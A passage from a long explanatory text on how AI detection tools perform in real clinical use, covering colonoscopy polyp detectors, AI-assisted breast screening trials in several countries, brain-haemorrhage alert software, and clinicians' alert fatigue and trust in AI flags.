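By these estimates, about 58 more people would need follow-up colonoscopy for each cancer prevented. The extra follow-up is far more certain than the benefit, because guidelines often call for an earlier repeat colonoscopy when the endoscopist has removed more adenomas. The ESGE majority gave more weight to the chance of avoiding cancer, while the minority gave more to the burden of follow-up, anxiety and overdiagnosis, meaning the detection of polyps that would never have caused harm. Sultan's *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* also cites cost among its reasons for making no recommendation.

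The simulation takes the link between ADR and cancer from comparisons of different endoscopists and applies it to the rise in ADR from AI. This is questionable because endoscopists with a high ADR may also be better at cleaning the bowel, exposing its lining and removing dangerous polyps completely. The extra adenomas found with AI are mainly tiny, so the same increase in ADR could prevent fewer cancers when it comes from AI.

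According to *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, endoscopists must remove more than 2,000 polyps of 5 mm or less to prevent one cancer. In the pooled trials, AI led to about four more polyps per ten colonoscopies, counting both adenomas and non-neoplastic polyps. By a rough calculation, if all of these were 5 mm or less, removing the extra 4,000 found in 10,000 colonoscopies would prevent about two cancers, not 11. The true figure could be higher because some of the extra polyps are larger, and because a cancer that begins as a tiny polyp may take more than ten years to develop.

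Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance; ‘close tradeoff’ of cost/benefit* (2025) reports that the evidence was insufficient to show whether polyp detection with AI prevented bowel cancer. The veterans' study has since strengthened the evidence that AI raises the ADR in ordinary practice, but it has no data on polyp size, so the dispute over tiny polyps remains unsettled. A large cluster-randomized trial under way in Europe is measuring bowel cancer cases and deaths directly.

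## AI in breast screening, from pilot to routine use

Endoscopists find an adenoma in roughly a third to a half of colonoscopies, but breast screening finds cancer in only about 6 to 15 of every 1,000 women. An AI that flags even 5% of healthy women will therefore raise several false alarms for every cancer. In European programmes that use two readers, a third radiologist or a panel decides whether to recall the woman for further tests if the readers disagree. This step, called arbitration, can stop a false flag before it affects a patient.

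### An extra reader in Hungary

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how MaMMa Klinika, a Hungarian screening provider with four sites, added an AI to its double reading. The usual readers worked without the AI. If they decided against recall but the AI rated the mammogram suspicious, another radiologist reviewed it with the areas the AI found suspicious marked, and made a new decision. Every flag at this stage therefore meant that the AI disagreed with the readers, and the AI could lead to extra recalls but could not cancel any.

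The clinic introduced the system in three phases. From April to September 2021, one senior radiologist reviewed the flags at one site. An extended pilot then covered all four sites, and three radiologists examined every flag before one of them made the final decision. Live use began in July 2022, with a single reviewer deciding on each flag. The published results run to January 2023.

| | Initial pilot | Extended pilot | Live use |
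|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3,746 | 9,112 | 15,953 |
| Cases sent for extra review | 396 (10.6%) | 1,024 (11.2%) | 1,186 (7.4%) |
| Extra recalls | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| Extra cancers | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| Extra cancers per 1,000 women | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Reviews per extra cancer | 66 | 79 | 108 |
| Reviews at a stricter threshold (simulated) | 89 (2.4%) | 274 (3.0%) | 457 (2.9%) |
| Extra cancers at that threshold | 5 | 11 | 10 |

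The extended pilot includes the women from the initial pilot, so the project found 24 extra cancers in total, not 30. Of the 17 with a known size, eight measured 10 mm or less.

The last two rows show how many reviews the stricter threshold would have avoided. Because it flags a subset of the same cases, Ng and colleagues could work out its results from the reviews already done. Across the extended pilot and live use, it would have avoided 1,479 reviews and missed three cancers, or nearly 500 reviews avoided for each cancer missed.

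Ng and colleagues conclude that the benefit carried over into daily practice, and the gain in live use was statistically significant. But the number of extra cancers found per 1,000 women halved between the extended pilot and live use. The extra recalls also became less accurate. All six women in the initial pilot who were recalled as extras had cancer, compared with 11 of the 48 in live use.

### Why the yield halved

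Chance could well explain the difference, because the comparison depends on 13 cancers in one phase and 11 in the other. If the true rate had stayed the same, a difference this large would arise about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 78% to a rise of 8%.

The original pilot site also supplied a smaller share of the mammograms in live use (30%) than in the extended pilot (63%), and the published results do not break down the extra cancers by site. The women's average age and the share with dense breasts hardly changed. The pilots had not left fewer cancers for the AI to find in live use, because the clinic invites women every two years and the live results end before most of the pilot group were due back.

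The AI may have found fewer additional cancers in live use than in the extended pilot because the ordinary readers missed fewer. The readers' own detection rose from 13.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the extended pilot to 14.9 in live use, and their recall rate rose from 7.0% to 7.7%. Including the cancers added by the AI, the totals were almost equal, at 15.3 and 15.6. The rise in the readers' detection could easily be due to chance, but if it was real, the AI's smaller contribution did not mean that more women left with an undetected cancer.

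The clinic raised the AI's threshold before live use to reduce the number of reviews, but this cannot be the main cause of the decline in yield. The same decline appears when the stricter threshold is simulated for all three phases, with yields of 1.3, 1.2 and 0.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women.

Reviewers recalled a growing share of the flagged women over the three phases (1.5%, 2.1% and 4.0%), although alert fatigue should have made that share fall. Part of the rise came from the higher threshold, which removed the weakest flags. Among cases above the stricter threshold, the share recalled was almost constant (5.6%, 5.1% and 5.3%), but a smaller proportion of those recalls led to a cancer diagnosis in each successive phase (5 of 5, 11 of 14 and 10 of 24).

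Either the flagged cases contained fewer cancers, or one reviewer judged them less accurately than three did. Finding out would require counting the interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds) among women whose flags the reviewers rejected, but Ng and colleagues had only two to nine months of follow-up.

The pooled result, just under one extra cancer per 1,000 women, is the safest guide to what another clinic might expect, and later results are close to it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* tested a newer version of the same software as an extra reader in Aberdeen in 2023. The AI flagged 1,345 of 10,889 women, and panels of two or three senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, or 1.0 per 1,000. Seven of the nine cancers with a known size were under 15 mm. ReachMD's *AI as a Third Reader in Breast Cancer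 Screening* (2026) reports that adding a different AI as a third reader in Germany raised detection from 6.8 to 7.5 per 1,000, but also increased recalls and the panels' workload.

The Aberdeen readers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the flags. In just over half of the cases they dismissed, earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, showed no notable change. Four of the 11 extra cancers had already been through arbitration, so at least one reader had suspected them before the AI flagged them, but the arbitrator had wrongly dismissed them.

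### Sweden's randomized trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) provides the best evidence that a gain from AI can hold at the cancer prevalence found in actual screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which covers 105,915 women who attended screening between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had ordinary double reading. For the other half, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the radiologists also used the AI to help detect cancers.

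Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Calculated with the standard formulas, d' was about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without it, so the gain in sensitivity reflects better discrimination and not just a more lenient criterion. Lund University reports that AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

The design of the MASAI trial probably helped to limit false alarms. An extra reader, as in Hungary, can only add recalls, but in MASAI about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Any false alarms caused by the AI's marks could therefore be offset by those avoided by not using a second radiologist.

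Based on the published rates, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, but interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Most of the roughly 80 additional cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening round or, in some women, might never have caused harm. In the AI's favour, Lund University describes the additional cancers as mostly small and invasive, with no spread to the lymph nodes.

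Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, notes that the trial used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and one round of screening. The results are also averages over 20 months of recruitment, so they cannot show whether the gain grew or shrank as radiologists got used to the AI.

### Germany's safety net

The PRAIM study followed a much larger group, 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the study's AI, which gave advice only when its confidence was high. It tagged 57% of examinations as normal. Its "safety net" acted as a second reader for the 1.5% of examinations it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious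 area marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.

Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 and accepted it for 1,077. A consensus conference, the German form of arbitration, then considered these cases. It recalled 541 women, 204 of whom had cancer. The table compares these alerts with the extra reviews in Hungary and Aberdeen.

| Setting | Flags reviewed per 1,000 women | Share of flags leading to recall | Cancers per 1,000 women | Flags per cancer |
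|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, live use | 74 | 4.0% | 0.7 | 108 |
| Hungary, live use, stricter threshold (simulated) | 29 | 5.3% | 0.6 | 46 |
| Aberdeen | 124 | 4.1% | 1.0 | 122 |
| Germany, safety net | 9 | 24% | 0.8 | 11 |

The German radiologists saw far fewer flags for a similar number of cancers, but the comparison overstates the safety net's advantage. The safety net appeared after one radiologist had judged an examination normal, while the Hungarian and Scottish reviewers saw only cases that the whole double-reading process had cleared. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have reported some of them. Even so, radiologists have much more reason to look again when one flag in 11 is correct than when one in 100 is.

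The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 3.7% with AI and 3.8% without it. These figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it, and the recall rate was higher with AI (4.5% against 3.8%).

Adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination. Some used the AI software to read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other methods of adjustment, which is reassuring, but MASAI's comparison of randomized groups is stronger evidence that false alarms did not rise.

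### Are the extra cancers small?

In PRAIM, detection of invasive cancers up to 10 mm rose only from 1.6 to 1.8 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, and this increase accounted for more than half of the overall gain. DCIS detection had also risen with the older American software.

Routine use in Denmark was followed by a clearer increase in the detection of small tumours. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the programme introduced AI, and the share of tumours up to 1 cm rose from 36.6% to 44.9%. False positives fell from 2.4% to 1.6% of women. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in the programme may have contributed.

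AI working alone seems to miss more of the smallest cancers than radiologists do. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI on 249,402 past Danish examinations, with its threshold set to match the average sensitivity of the first radiologist. The AI detected 62% of cancers up to 10 mm, compared with 69% for the radiologists. For cancers of 21 to 50 mm, however, the AI detected 56% and the radiologists 46%.

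That comparison is biased against the AI, because the size on record is the size at diagnosis. If a radiologist reported a small cancer, the woman had tests and it was recorded as small. If only the AI flagged it, nobody acted, and the cancer could grow for months before a doctor diagnosed it. The AI flagged 126 of the 558 cancers that emerged between screening rounds, while the first radiologists flagged 39. Some of those 126 were presumably small when the AI flagged them.

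### Screening with a single radiologist

In South Korea, as in the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so no colleague checks a decision to recall. Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in the Korean national programme in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*. According to *The AI-STREAM Study*, an account on the publisher's website, breast radiologists read the mammograms of 24,543 women first without AI and then with it. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* reports that the detection rate was 13.8% higher with AI and that recalls did not increase.

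Only the radiologist filtered out false alarms, and the preliminary results suggest that this was enough. But the radiologists knew during the first reading that they would get help afterwards, a weakness the design shares with the Plano study of 2001. The number of cancers was also small. The researchers plan to publish final results, including interval cancers, after 2026.

In a study at Johns Hopkins Medicine in Baltimore, published in March 2026, Emily Ambinder and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing different periods. Allegretto describes the results in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*. All the women had tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin layers.

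| | Before AI (2022–2023) | With AI (2024–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 21,630 | 24,520 |
| Recall rate | 12.3% | 12.8% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study does not rule out a useful gain. Its figures are compatible with anything from a 16% fall in detection to a 30% rise, a range that includes the German and Korean results. *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2026) describes a retrospective study of more than 100,000 tomosynthesis examinations in which radiologists found more cancers with AI without recalling more women.

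The Baltimore study is more informative about false alarms. The AI rated 61% of examinations as low risk, and only eight of the 171 cancers were in that group. Radiologists nevertheless recalled 8.5% of these women, about 1,280 of the 3,140 recalls. If they had recalled none of them, the recall rate would have fallen from 12.8% to 7.6%, but those eight cancers would have been missed. Few clinics would accept that trade-off outright, but the comparison shows that the AI's low-risk ratings contained information that radiologists did not fully use.

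The software was Transpara, and the Swedish radiologists in MASAI used an earlier version of it. The results could therefore differ partly because the two clinics used it differently. In Sweden the risk score changed who read the mammogram, whereas in Baltimore a radiologist still read every one. American radiologists also recall several times as many women as Swedish radiologists do, so they may already pick up some of the faint findings that an AI would add in Sweden.

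Removing low-risk examinations from human reading does not guarantee fewer recalls either. When Eisemann and colleagues simulated this for PRAIM, recalls fell by 15% compared with ordinary double reading. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports a prospective study of a similar arrangement, in which radiologists read only about a third of examinations. Detection rose by 15%, but so did recalls. The systems and programmes differed, but radiologists' behaviour may also have changed in ways a simulation cannot capture. Cancer is about three times as common among the examinations they still read, which, according to the low-prevalence effect, should make them more willing to report it.

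### What arbitration removes

Arbitration protects women from false alarms, but it can also discard correct flags. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with past mammograms from two London centres in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). It compared the original pair of readers with a pair in which Google's AI replaced the second reader. For both versions, 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated a total of 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules.

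The researchers knew which of the 45,602 women developed cancer over the next 39 months. The table shows the share of cancers that each version caught. In the figures before arbitration, a cancer counts as caught if either reader would have recalled the woman.

| | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
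| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The AI flagged many cancers years before the original diagnosis, but arbitration removed most of that advantage. After arbitration, total sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it. Both figures are low because the cancers counted include ones that no reader had found at the time.

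In signal detection terms, the arbitrators improved discrimination, raising d' from about 1.6 to 1.8 with the AI and from 1.5 to 1.8 without it. They also made the combined criterion stricter, raising it from 0.4 to 0.9 with the AI and from 0.6 to 0.9 without it. The arbitrators seem to have applied their usual standard for recall, even though the AI had sent them a different mix of cases.

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged for recall. They also overruled it on 93 women who had or later developed cancer, including 80 whose cancers the original screening had missed. In 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's position was known, the AI's boxes were in the wrong place, so the arbitrators correctly rejected the marked areas. In 24 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer. In another 20, it had marked the cancer along with other areas, which could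 have made the correct box less convincing.

The arbitrators reviewed old images and their decisions affected no patients, so they may have recalled more or fewer women than they would in practice. The study still shows that an AI's sensitivity before arbitration can greatly overstate what a screening programme will gain.

Replacing the second reader with AI saved about 40% of the total time, if one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. It also increased the number of arbitrated cases, from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the centre that also arbitrates cases both readers want to recall. The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for the NHS programme, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*.

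### Projecting from an enriched set

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* shows how an enriched test set can give a wrong estimate of false alarms even after a correction for prevalence. In the study, 85 of the 220 women had cancer. Projected to a prevalence of 0.6%, the results gave a PPV of 2.7% when the AI read first and 3.0% when a radiologist did.

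PRAIM is a check on these figures because its prevalence was almost the same. German radiologists recalled about 4% of women, and 15% of those recalled had cancer. In the projection, even the all-human pairs recalled 16.8%. The projection uses the readers' criterion from the enriched set, and the workflow had no arbitration after the second reading. The projected recall rates are therefore too high for ordinary screening, and the four-point gap between the AI and human first readers may also be smaller in practice.

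### Thresholds that do not carry over

A threshold that worked on past images can produce too many flags in a working clinic. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues first tested Google's AI on the past mammograms of 115,973 women, where it would have recalled 6.5%. They then ran it at 12 London screening sites in 2023 without showing its results to the radiologists. In about the first two weeks, its recall rate was 11.3% in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

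The researchers had chosen the threshold using images from 2016, and mammograms had changed since then. In the older data, the AI had already recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of machine, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. After the team raised the threshold, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. In a live programme, the original threshold would have sent arbitrators many extra cases, most of them false alarms, while they were forming their first impressions of the AI.

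A clinic can notice too many flags within days, but a drop in sensitivity is much harder to see. The London sites found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in the live test. If the AI's sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 80%, it would have missed about seven more of them, spread over several weeks and 12 sites.

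## Brain haemorrhage alerts in daily practice

A radiologist reading an emergency head CT has to judge a doubtful AI flag alone, whereas a European breast screening programme can send one to a panel. The radiologist also has to decide quickly, because a patient who is bleeding inside the skull may need surgery or a drug to reverse blood thinners. By January 2023, radiologists in the US Department of Veterans Affairs' teleradiology programme, who read scans remotely for the department's hospitals, were using an AI that flags such bleeds. Researchers there measured the software's error rates and later surveyed the radiologists about it.

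The software, CINA 1.0 from the French company Avicenna.ai, marks suspected bleeding on an overlay that radiologists can open while they read, which makes it a concurrent reader. Some radiologists complained that the overlay arrived only after they had dictated their report, and in those cases it was in effect a second reader.

### Why calcium and artefacts look like blood

Fresh blood absorbs more X-rays than brain tissue does, so it looks brighter on a CT scan, but other things in the skull are bright too. For *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (2026), neuroradiologists in Seoul measured bleeds using a computer map of everything between 30 and 150 Hounsfield units (the scale of CT density), which they corrected by hand. That range also includes some normal brain tissue and faint calcium deposits.

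A solid lump of calcium is much brighter than blood, but the partial volume effect, which also makes small lung nodules fainter, can dim a small fleck until it is about as bright as a bleed. Calcium often collects in the falx, the membrane between the two halves of the brain, and thin bleeds can lie along it too. Artefacts can also look like bleeds. Bone and metal can cause bright streaks, and if the patient moves, the edge of the skull may smear inwards and resemble a thin layer of blood.

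Small bleeds are harder to detect than large ones. The four products in the Seoul study missed between 17% and 35% of small bleeds and none of the large ones. Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in 48,208 scans at Emory University, where another product detected 95.9% of bleeds over 10 mm and 75.2% of smaller ones.

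### From the validation study to the veterans' scans

McLouth, Elstrott and colleagues, some of them from the manufacturer, tested CINA 1.0 on selected scans in *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2021). Researchers from the veterans' teleradiology program then tested it on consecutive scans from January 2023 to February 2024 in *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024).

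| | Validation study | Veterans' programme |
|---|---|---|
| Scans analysed | 814 | 58,321 |
| Prevalence of bleeding | 31% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Specificity | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| d' | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| PPV | 94% | 21% |

The PPV in the last column follows from the three rates above it:

PPV = (0.756 × 0.027) / [(0.756 × 0.027) + (0.079 × 0.973)] = 0.21

The software correctly flagged 1,192 scans, falsely flagged 4,464, and missed bleeds in 384. It falsely flagged about one in 13 scans without a bleed.

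The lower prevalence of haemorrhage explains only part of the fall in PPV. With the error rates from the validation study, the PPV at 2.7% prevalence would have been about 50%. Most of the remaining fall came from the false-alarm rate, which had tripled. McLouth and colleagues calculated the PPV only for prevalences down to 10%, where it was still 80%, so a hospital relying on their figures would have expected far fewer false flags than the veterans' radiologists saw.

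The software was therefore worse in practice at telling bleeds from other bright spots, whatever its threshold. Four-fifths of the bleeds in the validation study were on scans from the company that had supplied the training scans, which may have made them easier to detect. A larger share of small bleeds could also have lowered sensitivity in practice. All 22 bleeds that the software missed in the validation study were under 5 mL, and it found 71.8% of bleeds that size. But small bleeds could account for the whole drop in sensitivity only if they made up about 87% of the veterans' bleeds, and they would not explain the extra false alarms. Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, list artefacts, calcifications, old strokes and the after-effects of surgery among the causes of false alarms. They also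 report that the software returned an error on 5.5% of scans, which the accuracy figures exclude.

Sensitivity can fall with little change in discrimination. Chavoshi and colleagues say the product performed worse at Emory than in its FDA clearance data, because its sensitivity was 81.5% rather than 93.6%. But its specificity was higher at Emory (97.4% against 92.3%). By the standard formulas, d' was 2.8 at Emory and 2.9 in the clearance data, so most of the difference seems to come from a stricter criterion.

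### An extra minute for each false flag

Radiologists took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read a clear scan with a false flag, and 8 minutes 38 seconds to read one without a flag. Over 14 months, the extra minute added up to about 77 hours. They might have spent some of that time anyway, because scans with old surgical damage or heavy calcification take longer to read.

The survey came later, in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, 2026), which reports answers from 65 radiologists, 23 of them neuroradiologists. The figures below are the shares who agreed or strongly agreed.

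| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| Time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| The AI correctly identifies most bleeds | 32.3% |
| The AI makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% |
| The AI has reduced my reading time | 10.8% |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
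| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 32.3% |
| I would recommend continued use | 29.2% |

The answer on whether the software identified most bleeds is odd, because it had flagged three-quarters of them. Some radiologists may have answered neutrally, which counts as not agreeing. False alarms may also have lowered radiologists' opinion of the software's sensitivity, much as false red cues led the students in Wiczorek's experiment to stop using green ones. In the free-text comments, 22 radiologists complained of false alarms and only four of missed bleeds.

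Opinions varied widely. One radiologist asked the department to remove the AI, and another called it great. Neuroradiologists were more likely than other radiologists to say that false alarms took more time than the tool was worth (52% against 24%). This was the one comparison Del Gaizo had chosen in advance, but only 22 people agreed with the statement. Radiologists with strong feelings may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

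Endoscopists in the same health system were much more tolerant of their polyp detector's false alarms, perhaps because they can usually dismiss a false box at a glance. The detector also increased polyp detection, a benefit not shown for the haemorrhage software.

### Trust when the AI disagrees

When the AI agrees with a radiologist, the report stays the same, although this may reassure a radiologist who was unsure. The AI can add a finding only by disagreeing, and just two of the 65 radiologists said they trusted it when it disagreed with them.

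Their distrust was probably well founded. Suppose the veterans' radiologists, working alone, would miss 5% of bleeds, or 79 of the 1,576 in the study. Software with a sensitivity of 75.6% would flag about 60 of those. It also raised 4,464 false flags, so only 1.3% of disagreement flags would be correct. If 65 radiologists had shared the scans equally, each would have seen about 69 false flags in 14 months and at most one that caught a missed bleed. The true yield could be lower, because small bleeds are hard for both the software and the radiologist to detect.

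However, a radiologist can benefit from a flag without trusting it, just by looking again, and the extra minute suggests that many did. On the same assumption, 77 hours of extra reading would have found 60 more bleeds, or about one every 77 minutes. That may be worthwhile for a condition this dangerous, even though a third of the radiologists thought the tool was not worth the time. Whether it is depends heavily on how many bleeds they would really have missed, which the study could not measure. It used the radiologist's final report as the reference standard, so any correct flag that a radiologist rejected counted as a false alarm.

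The survey question also covers two kinds of disagreement, one where the AI flags a scan that the radiologist thinks is clear and one where it misses a bleed that the radiologist can see. Trusting the AI in the second case would be dangerous, since it missed nearly a quarter of bleeds. A radiologist could reasonably take the AI's flags seriously without assuming that an unflagged scan is clear, but the question does not allow for that answer.

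### Detection with and without AI in Alabama

*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) compared radiologists' performance at the University of Alabama at Birmingham before and after they began using an AI. Of 9,954 head CTs from 2021, radiologists read 3,716 without the AI and 6,238 with it. A pop-up window alerted them when the AI flagged a possible bleed.

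Sensitivity was 98.6% without the AI and 98.9% with it, a difference well within chance. Reports on scans with a bleed took 147 minutes without the AI and 150 with it, which was not a significant difference either. Specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%, a statistically significant change. That is about five more false reports of a bleed per 1,000 clear scans, as one would expect if radiologists had accepted a few of the AI's false flags.

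These radiologists missed so few bleeds that an AI could add little. If the veterans' radiologists were equally good, the 77 hours would have yielded about 17 extra bleeds, or one every four and a half hours. Prevalence was also above 20% in Alabama, so low prevalence cannot explain the lack of benefit. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI* notes that the study was not randomized and that the pop-up was not linked to the radiologists' worklist. An alert that doesn't move a scan up the list may do little to speed up the report.

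### Three algorithms on the same scans

There was more room to improve readings at a Stockholm hospital, where a radiologist on call, typically a trainee, reads each emergency head CT and a specialist reads it again within a few days. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three products on 3,902 of these scans, of which 176 (4.5%) showed a bleed. Two manufacturers asked to remain anonymous. The third was Aidoc, which, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, also made the software used in Alabama.

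| | Sensitivity | False alarms | PPV | First reader's 24 misses flagged | Second reader's 8 misses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 61.4% | 105 | 51% | 3 or 6 | 2 or 3 |
| Algorithm B | 63.6% | 94 | 54% | 3 | 3 |
| Aidoc | 90.3% | 39 | 80% | 17 | 6 |

The paper's tables give different counts for algorithm A. The first readers' sensitivity would rise from 86.4% alone to 96.0% with Aidoc or 88.1% with algorithm B. The specialists' sensitivity would rise from 95.5% to 98.9% with Aidoc.

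These combined figures are upper limits. Järlevi and colleagues assumed that the radiologist would accept every correct flag and dismiss every false one, but nobody in the veterans' survey described anything close to that. The study also counted a scan as clear if both radiologists and all three algorithms had called it clear. The figures therefore leave out any bleed that all five missed, and every bleed that the specialists are recorded as missing was caught by at least one algorithm.

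The difference between the products is even larger for disagreement flags alone. If the first reader had used Aidoc, at least 30% of these flags would have been correct (17 of no more than 56), compared with 3% or 4% for algorithm B. A trainee would have good reason to take Aidoc's disagreement flags seriously and would soon learn to expect little from algorithm B's. For the specialists, at least 13% of Aidoc's disagreement flags would have been correct, so better readers have less reason to trust the same software.

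Algorithm A's mistakes were mostly predictable. Of the 110 structures it wrongly marked, 85 were at the falx or a nearby venous sinus, one of the channels that drain blood from the brain. A radiologist could learn to dismiss such flags almost at once. That would save time, but it would also make it easier to dismiss a flag on a real bleed in the same place. Algorithm B's errors were more scattered, and the reviewers could find no possible cause for 17 of them.

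Most of the bleeds the radiologists missed were very small and shallow, over the upper surface of the brain. The product at Emory was relatively weak there too, finding 77% of bleeds confined to that surface. Aidoc did well on the Stockholm misses, but there were only 24 of them. The hospital plans to test the software in live use.

### What an override rate measures

Hospitals had trouble with ignored alerts long before they bought imaging AI. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. The usual measure of their response is the override rate, the share of alerts they dismiss. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 papers and found override rates from 49% to 96%. Little seems to have changed since. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical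 Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

Many overrides are sound decisions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who dismissed alerts most often in a group of primary care practices. Reviewers judged 68% of them appropriate. Some of the other 32% involved drug combinations that put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

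*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians override alerts. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. This predicts lower acceptance wherever alerts are more numerous. The other is desensitization, in which clinicians respond less to an alert as they get used to it, so acceptance should decline over time even if the number of alerts stays the same.

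The team used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received more than 1.2 million reminders for things like vaccines and screening tests. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept each one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

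The team found no support for desensitization. They followed six new reminders from their introduction, and only one, for flu vaccines, showed an early peak followed by a fall, probably because it became less relevant as patients got the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians already received thousands a year, so they may have become desensitized to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. The evidence for overload also has a weakness, because clinicians have often already considered a repeated reminder, so rejecting it may be sensible.

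Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The alerts asked them to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The decline is consistent with desensitization, although doctors may also have learned which alerts were unlikely to lead to a suitable patient.

### Dismissal, decline and the limits of a survey

Readers who steadily and sensibly dismiss poor flags differ from those with alert fatigue, whose response to alerts falls. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* drew a similar distinction, saying of a hospital's poor alerts that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

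Each radiologist answered the veterans' survey only once, so it cannot show whether trust in the AI fell over time or was low from the start. Only 3.1% trusted the AI when it disagreed with them. The survey does show that radiologists were dissatisfied, and why, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to keep the software. Repeating it every few months would show whether opinion was getting worse. But it would still rely on what radiologists report about themselves, and few people would readily admit to careless reading. The share who said they looked less thoroughly at scans the AI had left unflagged, 6.2%, may therefore be too low.

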